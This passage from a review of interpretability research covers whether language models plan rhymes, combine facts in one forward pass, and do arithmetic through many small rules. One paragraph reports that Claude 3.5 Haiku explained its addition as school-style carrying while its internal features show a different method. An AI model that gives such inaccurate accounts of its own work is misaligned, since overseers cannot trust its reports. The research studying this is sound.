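The 70 per cent figure measures how well an inserted plan controls the line, not how often Haiku plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model sometimes improvises.

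### Information that the model may not use

Earlier work relied mostly on reading activations. Pal and colleagues (2023) decoded upcoming tokens from the activations at a single position, though they didn't call this planning, and Men and colleagues (2024) reported planning representations in particular models. Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict features of a model's answer from its activations on the prompt. Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) decoded the topic of the next paragraph from activations at the break before it. Both groups took successful decoding as evidence of planning.

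Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass such a test, because a probe could predict its later tokens perfectly even though it has nothing to plan. They also repeated a version of the experiment by Dong and colleagues, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of the four most common animals would appear, with an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7 in most layers of Llama-3 8B.

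They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found the model's plan, the animal should have changed to match. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal still appeared. This doesn't rule out a plan, since the rest of the prompt was unchanged and could have encoded the choice. But the readable information at the last token didn't decide the animal, so the probe result can't support the claim that the model had planned it there. The paragraph-topic result also rests on decoding alone.

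*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applied both kinds of test to couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui used probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes at the first token of the new line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. In ordinary text, probes used to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So these models hold extra information about the rhyme at the line break.

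To find out whether the models use it, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" or in "fear", and a successful patch from the "fear" prompt made the other prompt's second line "and hoped that someone would appear". These are the percentages of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

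| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3 27B relies on the line break. Patching a single layer at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. The rhyme information moves there around layer 30 of 62, where patching the rhyme word stops working and patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Transferring only the information those heads had taken from the rhyme word recovered about 90 per cent of the single-layer effect.

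The other models get the rhyme from the first line's last word while they write the second line, which doesn't require a plan. Someone who improvised the second line and looked back at "fright" just before the end would also switch rhymes if the word had been changed to "fear". In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, the copy of the rhyme at the line break is readable but has almost no effect, perhaps because attention collects it there and no later computation uses it.

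Even for Gemma-3 27B, these experiments show less than the Haiku study does. They used only five pairs of prompts, and each prompt included the first three words of the second line. Ma and Rui measured whether the last word changed, but didn't test whether the model had chosen the preceding words to fit it.

### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as having planned only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). Haiku met both conditions when it wrote "like" to lead up to "rabbit".

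Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, using 985 first lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. In one couplet the first line ended in "stayed" and the model continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began this line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound of "stayed" were active. The model then used that sound to choose a matching word. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the end-of-line features too early, the models rhymed too early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

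Qwen-3 models come close to improvising when they write couplets. To check this, researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the words leading up to it changed as well. But when the researchers removed the last word and asked the model to finish the line with the new rhyme, it was about as likely to succeed after the original words as after the changed ones. They conclude that even the larger models do little backward planning in couplets.

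In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed rhymes by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations at one token. To steer from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they averaged the activations at the end of lines of each kind, subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average, and added 1.5 times the difference. With a first line that ended in "brick", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After steering, it was more likely to end the line with "sun and rain" than with "every trick".

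The test for backward planning removes the first line. The model sees only "And stood for years, enduring every" and has to add a word, without any sign that the line belongs to a couplet. If it still chooses a word like "trick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must make that ending more likely. All 23 models passed. Lines the models had written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as often as normal lines led to the original one. This helps rule out the first line's subject as the reason for the rhyme, because steering changed the rhyme without changing the first line.

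The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished the line, which strongly favoured that rhyme whatever words came before it. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive to small influences from those words, but it doesn't show how early the influence began. A model that starts planning for "rain" two words before the end will write "sun and", which is enough to make "rain" likely.

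Other evidence points to short plans. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. Copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run recovered 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only towards the end. Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen-3 14B that promote "night" shortly before the model writes "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary stories, models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit, such as "had a recurring dream". These features played a part in only a small minority of couplets. So most of the open models seem to plan a closing phrase at best, whereas Haiku sometimes chooses its last word before the line begins.

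Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, usually in early layers. As with patching, this may be equivalent to changing that word in the input. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. In these two models it also changed the words before the rhyme, so they provide the strongest evidence among the open models of a plan that exists before the second line starts and causally affects it.

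Even the plans of Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3 27B may be less specific than Haiku's. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the two models to end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. Steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3 27B, less than it did for whole groups of rhymes. The models may mainly store the sound that the last word needs. In NicholasKees and janus's terms, that sound is a constraint on the answer, while Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" are candidate answers.

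### Shorter plans in smaller models

Much simpler sentences also require a model to anticipate a later word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant", and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen tested this with 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and the models of intermediate size fell between these rates.

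Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures. In another task, the prompt said that there were five dogs and that four went away, and the models had to continue "Now there". The small models wrote "are 1", so they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for the planned word. A transcoder turns the activations $h$ that enter a feed-forward step into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and uses these to approximate the step's output $h'$:

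$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad h' \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

To test a feature, the researchers changed its strength in $z$ to get $z_{\text{new}}$, then added $W_{\text{dec}}(z_{\text{new}} - z)$ to the real output. For example, multiplying an "accountant" feature's strength of 2 by five adds 8 times that feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the output.

Setting these features to zero made models that had correctly written "an" less likely to do so. Multiplying them by five greatly improved results where a model had failed, while multiplying other active features chosen at random did not. The improvement appeared even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they have a weak version of the same mechanism. Neither change made much difference when the right answer was "a", probably because models choose "a" by default.

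The feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, which would not count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the changes while holding all the other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features that promote "an". This is good evidence that the model plans, though only one word ahead.

Planning therefore tends to improve with size, but not always. Gemma2 9B has a usable plan at the line break, while the larger Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 70B do not. Maar and colleagues also found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason why ordinary training might do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from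 its mistake. In reinforcement learning it does, which might create more pressure to plan.

### Features that happen to help later

A model can use information about a later word without having prepared it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why computation at one position helps at later ones. Under pre-caching, the model computes information that is no use at the current position but will help later. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and some of this turns out to be useful later.

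Patching can't separate the two, because later passes may depend on breadcrumbs just as much. Wu and colleagues changed the training instead. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. (The weights are the same everywhere, but one can work out the effect of each use separately.) Ordinary training follows the gradient

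$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the model for computing something at position $i$ that reduces a later error. Wu and colleagues trained what they call a myopic model using only the terms with $j = i$, so its training did not reward preparing for later positions. If it performs nearly as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

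They first constructed a task that requires preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a signal. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but when the signal is on, it has to produce

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

The task never requires the sine of the current number at the current position. A small transformer can do the task easily if it computes each sine when the number arrives, but it can't compute ten sines at once. In one version, the signal was on only 1 per cent of the time, so any particular sine had about a 90 per cent chance ($0.99^{10}$) of never being needed. The ordinary model still computed the sines in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

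Transformers therefore learn to prepare when the task requires it. On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found little difference between myopic and normal training for GPT-2, a small model, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. For the larger Pythia 2.8B, preparation was no longer negligible. But these comparisons average over all kinds of text, and couplets are rare, so a model could prepare its rhymes without changing the average much.

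The distinction between breadcrumbs and preparation also matters less for planning than it first appears. In the "accountant" case, the model needs the later word immediately to choose "an". Breadcrumbs would be enough to explain the feature, but the model would still be choosing one word to suit another it hasn't written yet. The features in Haiku look more like preparation. Both of its lines begin "His hunger was", so at the line break the choice between "rabbit" and "habit" apparently made little difference to the next word. However, nobody has compared Haiku with a myopic version of itself, and a single couplet is limited evidence.

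### Different machinery for different tasks

We would expect a model with a general planner to use the same parts for different tasks. Maar and colleagues tested this with questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". When they steered at the end of a question towards the other answer, all 23 models gave that answer more often and changed their choice of article to match. But in Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme contributed little to this, and a head in a later layer was particularly important. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. They expect models to acquire planning piece by piece, starting with the tasks that matter most for predicting text.

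Maar and colleagues tried one harder case on Gemma-3 27B. The model was told that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, so it should answer "Now there are 3". When they steered it towards an answer of 1, it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of attempts at this question and "1" in 58 per cent. When they only supplied the word "is", the model never went on to write "1". So in this example steering changed the planned number, and the verb changed to match. The effect was much weaker on other questions, and steering towards 3 seldom worked.

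*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's activations contain about later tokens before it writes the next one, and compares the results across tasks. In text generated from a formal grammar, the information fell off steadily after the next few tokens, but in a path-finding task it remained high for tokens much further ahead. This fits the idea that models look further ahead when a task requires it, but it doesn't establish that the models used this information.

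### Candidates without a known score

Haiku meets the strong functional account's requirements for look-ahead in the couplets where researchers found planned words, because it has information about how the line will end and its earlier words depend on that information. Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3 27B also meet the requirements if information about the rhyme sound, without the specific word, is enough. For the other open models, the evidence supports at most a short plan for the end of the line.

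Search in the narrow sense also requires the model to score its candidates against an objective. Haiku has candidates, since "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and it uses "habit" when researchers suppress "rabbit". It chooses the more strongly active word, much as the Sokoban network chooses the more strongly active path. But we don't know what the strength measures. Haiku may choose "rabbit" just because rabbits are associated with carrots, without comparing the lines the two words would lead to. Nobody has found activations in Haiku that represent how good either line would be.

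The experiment with "green" gives some reason to doubt that the model makes such a comparison. A process that checked whether candidates rhymed should have rejected "green", yet the model wrote a sensible line towards it. The Sokoban network, by contrast, often resisted bad moves that researchers had written into its plan. The "green" result is only weak evidence against evaluation in Haiku, because the researchers may have inserted the word so strongly that it overrode any check. A better test would use first lines whose most obvious rhyme is hard to build a good second line around. If the model replaced that rhyme with a less obvious one at the line break because of where each would lead, it would be much closer to searching.

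The structural account has less support. The features for a planned word seem to be the same ones that respond to the word wherever it appears, so "rabbit" is identifiable as a goal mostly because its features are active at the line break, before the word has appeared in the text. Researchers can change that goal without changing any weights, as they could in the tree network. But they haven't found a separate process that evaluates goals, and the differences between tasks are evidence against a single planner that they could remove or redirect.

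## Language models that answer multi-step questions without writing the steps

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but the model can't write "Texas" because the next token has to be the answer. It may identify Texas during the forward pass and use it to find the capital, which would count as reasoning, or it may go straight from Dallas to Austin because so many texts mention the two cities together. Similarly, a model that completes "226 − 68 =" correctly might follow a procedure for subtraction or get the answer some other way.

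### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced Haiku's answer with the method they had used on its rabbit couplet. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promoted features that prepare the model to name a capital. Together these promoted "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas, so the model used both routes at once.

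The researchers did the tracing on a more readable imitation of Haiku, so they checked the result on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, the model wrote something that wasn't a capital.

Researchers took the features for California from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. In a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. The step that finds a capital must use whichever state it receives. Some swaps to places that aren't US states also worked but needed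 stronger changes to the activations.

This is good evidence of two-step reasoning on one question, but it doesn't show how common such reasoning is, because Lindsey and colleagues chose to present their successes. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### How often models combine two facts

Counting correct answers would overstate how often models combine facts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear in the same texts, or because the United States is a common answer to such questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training,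 along with questions that models could guess.

On the remaining questions, models did sometimes combine facts they knew, and how often they did so depended on the type of intermediate answer. Larger models tended to do better, although Yang and colleagues found that the benefit of size also varied with the type. Models were much more reliable when they wrote out the steps.

Invented facts give even tighter control, since no existing text can contain a shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on such facts. A model might learn from separate texts that Orla is married to Tam and that Tam was born in Lima, and then have to name the birthplace of Orla's spouse. Llama 3 8B answered every question about a single fact correctly, and it usually got the combined questions right when it could write out the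 steps. Without written steps it got none of them right, and it gave the right answer hardly more probability than a random answer from the test. Models could answer without written steps, however, when only one fact was invented and they already knew the other from ordinary training.

The limit on depth may explain part of this. A model can't look up Tam's birthplace until it has identified Tam, so the second fact must be available in a later layer than the first. Fine-tuning may store both facts in the same layers, whereas a fact that appears in thousands of ordinary texts might be available at several depths. In a post about the experiments, the researchers warn against strong conclusions in either direction. Failures on invented facts may come from training unlike that of leading models, and successes on real facts may depend on unnoticed shortcuts.

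In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three or four steps. The models learned to answer in one pass, but the number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. Training on easier questions first reduced the data required but didn't eliminate the problem. The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs needed fewer layers because every edge was in the prompt, which let them work in parallel. A model that recalls facts from its weights can't easily do the same, because the fact it needs at each step depends on the previous answer.

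### Reading the unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for unspoken steps in newer Claude models. Their tool develops the logit lens from the chess study, which skips a network's later layers. The new version estimates what those layers would usually do. For each layer $l$, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at position $t$ affects the final activations at that position and every later position $t'$. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

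$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_l$ and passing the result to the output stage gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations would tend to make the model write in some context, even if it doesn't write them in this one.

In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this word, the researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the model's activations and changed nothing else. For example, an activation with five units of "spider" and one of "ant" would end up with one of "spider" and five of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

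They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the alternative in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These 2026 figures measure how often a swap redirected the answer, not how many two-step questions the models can solve. Some swaps may have failed because the model was using a shortcut, and others because the word's direction in the activations poorly matched the concept.

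In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model had identified the animal before it had the number of legs. If swapping the animals changed the answer only because "spider" also partly encodes "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of each intermediate concept without their lens and split it into two parts. The first part, made up of directions that the lens associates with words, accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. Most of what a probe could read about the intermediate concept therefore had little effect on the answer.

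Longer calculations can also leave a visible sequence. Opus 4.5 answers "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's ranking in that order. 21 does so about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer. This is stronger evidence than the order alone, and it shows that a single pass contains a series of steps, each depending on the one before.

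The "global workspace" of the title comes from a neuroscience theory in which many brain processes read from one shared store. The comparison is useful here because the format of an intermediate result also seems to be shared. When the researchers swapped France for China in the intermediate result, the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, or 101 at double strength. They often failed for number words, either because the models do some of their work on small numbers elsewhere or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

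Not everything a model does depends on this format. With a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author that Sonnet 4.5 named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, reports that a model prevented from using these representations still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities. For the structural account, the study provides evidence of hidden reasoning and also identifies a format in which several kinds of intermediate result appear and which several later processes read. It isn't evidence of search, since none of these questions requires the model to score alternatives.

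### Logic problems answered at once

Models may have seen the facts needed to answer questions about Dallas or spiders combined in their training data. This is less likely for logic problems with arbitrary letters. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is" and required "True" or "False" as the next token. The symbol ¬ means "not", so the right answer here is "True". In about half the problems, the model first had to derive the value of another letter.

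Each problem came in two versions with opposite answers, which usually differed in one fact. A model that always wrote "True" could get many single prompts right but would never get both versions right, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. These are the 2026 results, in per cent:

| Model | Correct, facts first | Both versions correct, facts first | Correct, formula first | Both versions correct, formula first |
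|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 38.4 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 35.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

The Qwen3 models can clearly do much of this in one pass. The other two score not far above chance when they must answer both versions correctly. The figures are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do, because all four of these models are small by comparison.

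Chen and colleagues then replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with an average. Replacing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, replacing the formula in the middle layers, and replacing the final question in the late layers. The order was the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the layout of the prompt. In the middle layers, the model also appeared to look up the value of each letter in the formula. On two-step problems, the facts still mattered in the late layers.

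This fits a model that collects the facts, applies the formula and then answers. But a collection of special rules could also work in stages, and showing when each part of a prompt matters is less specific evidence than finding an intermediate value and swapping it. The researchers analysed only problems for which a model got both versions right, so their account doesn't cover the failures.

### Subtraction by many small rules

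*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different kind of computation in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits used in column subtraction.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. Each of these layers contains many thousands of neurons, individual units that switch on for some inputs and raise or lower the scores of particular outputs. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 across 16 layers, were enough to recover most of the model's performance, and 91 per cent of these neurons could be matched to simple rules.

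One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to whether a number is even, or to some other pattern in one or both numbers. No neuron needs to know that the answer is 158. The following rules, of which only the range from 150 to 180 comes from the study, show how they could still produce it. Each rule gives one point to every answer it allows:

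| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even minus even is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A number ending in 6 minus one ending in 8 ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The correct answer scores highest because it alone satisfies all four rules. The rules can apply in any order or all at once, and none involves borrowing from the tens column. Without the last rule, 156 and 158 would tie, and the model would be right only some of the time.

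The real rules overlap much more, and losing one does less harm. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of rule, average accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95 to 66 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing neurons from several of the rules relevant to a problem did far more damage than removing the same number from irrelevant rules. When the intact model made a mistake, it usually still had relevant rules, but they gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

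This isn't memorization of individual sums, because there are about half a million additions in which both numbers and the result lie between 0 and 1,000, and only a few thousand neurons are involved. The word "heuristic" can also make the rules sound cruder than they are. For example, a neuron that detects subtraction results between 150 and 180 has to roughly subtract one number from the other.

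Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used two sets of features to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. If the estimate allows numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 fits. The model doesn't have to carry the 1 from the units column, because the rough estimate already includes it. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the features active during the calculation don't support that explanation.

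### One method for sums on a clock

Some small networks use a single mechanism to add. Nikankin and colleagues contrast their result with studies of networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, $8 + 7$ is 3. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on such sums had learned to represent numbers as angles.

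With twelve numbers, each step is 30 degrees. The number 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210, which add up to 450 degrees, or 90 after a full turn. That is the angle for 3. The network can get the cosine of the combined angle from the separate ones with the identity

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that depends on how far its angle is from the combined one. For numbers $a$ and $b$ on a clock with $p$ hours, the score is

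$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{p}\right)$$

where each $k$ is a different speed of rotation. With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer, 3, scores 1 and its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. If the network adds $k = 5$, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0 and the nearest rivals, 1 and 5, score 1. The same formula works for every sum, with no special rule for even numbers or for results in a certain range.

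These networks can take a long time to learn the method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples but keeps failing on new ones, then abruptly starts to get the new ones right. As it does so, measures of its internal complexity usually fall, as one would expect if a compact method had replaced many stored answers.

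Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar replacement in Pythia-6.9B and didn't find one. They examined versions of the model saved between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. The model's rules accumulated gradually, and those still present at the end already accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rules' contribution in the earlier versions. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which makes it unlikely that the model relied early on a separate method that later disappeared.

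The contrast isn't absolute, since another study found that language models fine-tuned on arithmetic use periodic features much like the angles above. Nikankin and colleagues cite and accept this finding but regard such features as one component among many. They also note that their result may not apply to models that read numbers digit by digit, and that they sorted neurons into categories people thought of in advance.

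### Whether to call it reasoning

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that what language models do should not be called reasoning. Dictionaries and surveys mostly define reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer instead describes a language model as a function that assigns a probability distribution over next tokens to each context, trained to match the statistics of text. On this account, when its outputs follow a rule of logic, they do so because the training text had that regularity. Højer prefers the word "inference", which statisticians already use for drawing conclusions from data.

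The argument comes with a useful measure. If $t$ is a change to a prompt that preserves its logic, such as renaming the letters, a logical system should give nearly the same probabilities before and after:

$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

$V$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 in one version and 0.7 in the other, with the rest on "False", the distance is 0.2. Putting the formula before the facts also preserves the logic of a problem, but in Chen and colleagues' results it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 87.0 to 74.2 per cent.

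This is a fair objection to calling the model's logic systematic. But describing a model as a function from contexts to probabilities can't show that it doesn't reason, because the three programs for the counter game implement the same function and only one of them searches. The swap from Texas to California is evidence about how the model reaches its answer, which Højer's description leaves out. A requirement of perfect consistency would also rule out human reasoning.

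Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that when a base model reaches a valid conclusion, this may be a by-product of producing plausible text. Base models are trained only to continue text, and that training doesn't favour correct continuations over plausible ones. For example, a known circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" because it suppresses the name that has already appeared twice. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which is correct, but it would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which is a fallacy.

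Chan and colleagues include the arithmetic study among the work affected, since its models were base models. Their objection is a good reason not to assume that models trained to follow instructions do arithmetic in the same way. It doesn't undermine the finding about the base models, which concerns how they get their answers, not whether they aim for correct answers. Haiku, which was trained to follow instructions, also added two numbers by combining partial results.

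Under a functional definition, a forward pass counts as reasoning if an intermediate result plays the right part in producing the answer. The Dallas question meets this test, at least for the route through Texas. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four jointly sufficient conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes robust behaviour possible, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The Texas features meet these conditions reasonably well, since changing them changes the answer in the way one would expect from their content. Many of the arithmetic neurons do too. Representation is therefore evidence against the view that a model is only a lookup table, but it doesn't show whether the model is reasoning or applying a rule that responds to what is represented.

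Beckmann and Queloz describe three levels of understanding, each tied to a type of mechanism, instead of giving a single verdict. At the first level, a model has a feature that unites the many ways of referring to one thing. At the second, it connects such features into facts about the world. At the third and highest, it replaces separate facts with a compact principle that explains them. They expect sophisticated mechanisms to coexist with crude ones in the same model. This fits the Dallas question well, because Haiku has a concept of Texas and connects it with Dallas and Austin, but also uses a shortcut. The modular-addition network has reached the highest level on its one task. The rules for "226 − 68 =" are harder to place, since they are more general than stored facts but no single principle replaces them.

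The three levels concern understanding, but a model could understand a principle without taking any intermediate step. The network that adds on a clock may be an example. It understands the structure of its task better than Llama 3 does, but it applies a single formula. It is therefore less clearly reasoning than Opus 4.5, which passes through 21 and 42 on the way to its answer.

Generalizing well to new problems isn't sufficient for a set of heuristics to count as reasoning, however large the set, since the rule about dividing counters by four also gets new problems right, in one step. How well heuristics generalize also depends on which new problems are considered. The feature that Haiku uses for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model has to work out a year from a journal's volume number. When Lindsey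 and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9 in one citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature generalizes impressively across contexts, but heuristics can still fail on longer numbers. A rule tied to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result in the millions, whereas column subtraction works for numbers of any length.

A better criterion is whether later steps use what the rules produce. In the citation, the last digit is an intermediate result that later features turn into a year, and in "(4 + 5) * 3" Haiku uses the 9 as an input to the multiplication. Such rules are parts of a chain of reasoning, even though each is only a small learned heuristic. Some neurons in Llama 3 also pass information to later layers. Many others just add to the scores of possible answers, and a model with only such neurons would be taking a weighted vote.

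## What behavioural tests, probes and interventions can settle

Llama 3 8B solves a subtraction problem through something like a vote among small rules and gets 158. Column subtraction would give the same number, so the answer alone doesn't show which method the model used. Identifying the method required editing individual neurons, and even the results of such edits are compatible with more than one account of what a network does.

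### Good performance and good heuristics

Behavioural tests bear directly on the weak functional account, which requires only the right answers over a wide enough range of inputs, but they can't confirm the other accounts. Suppose a set of chess heuristics picks the wrong move in 1 per cent of positions. Its chance of getting 300 random positions right is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent, so a test of that length would probably expose it. Heuristics that fail in one position in 100,000 would almost certainly pass. A high score rules out poor heuristics, and the size of the task rules out Block's lookup table, but good heuristics remain possible. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that both recurrent networks and language models can behave alike while computing differently.

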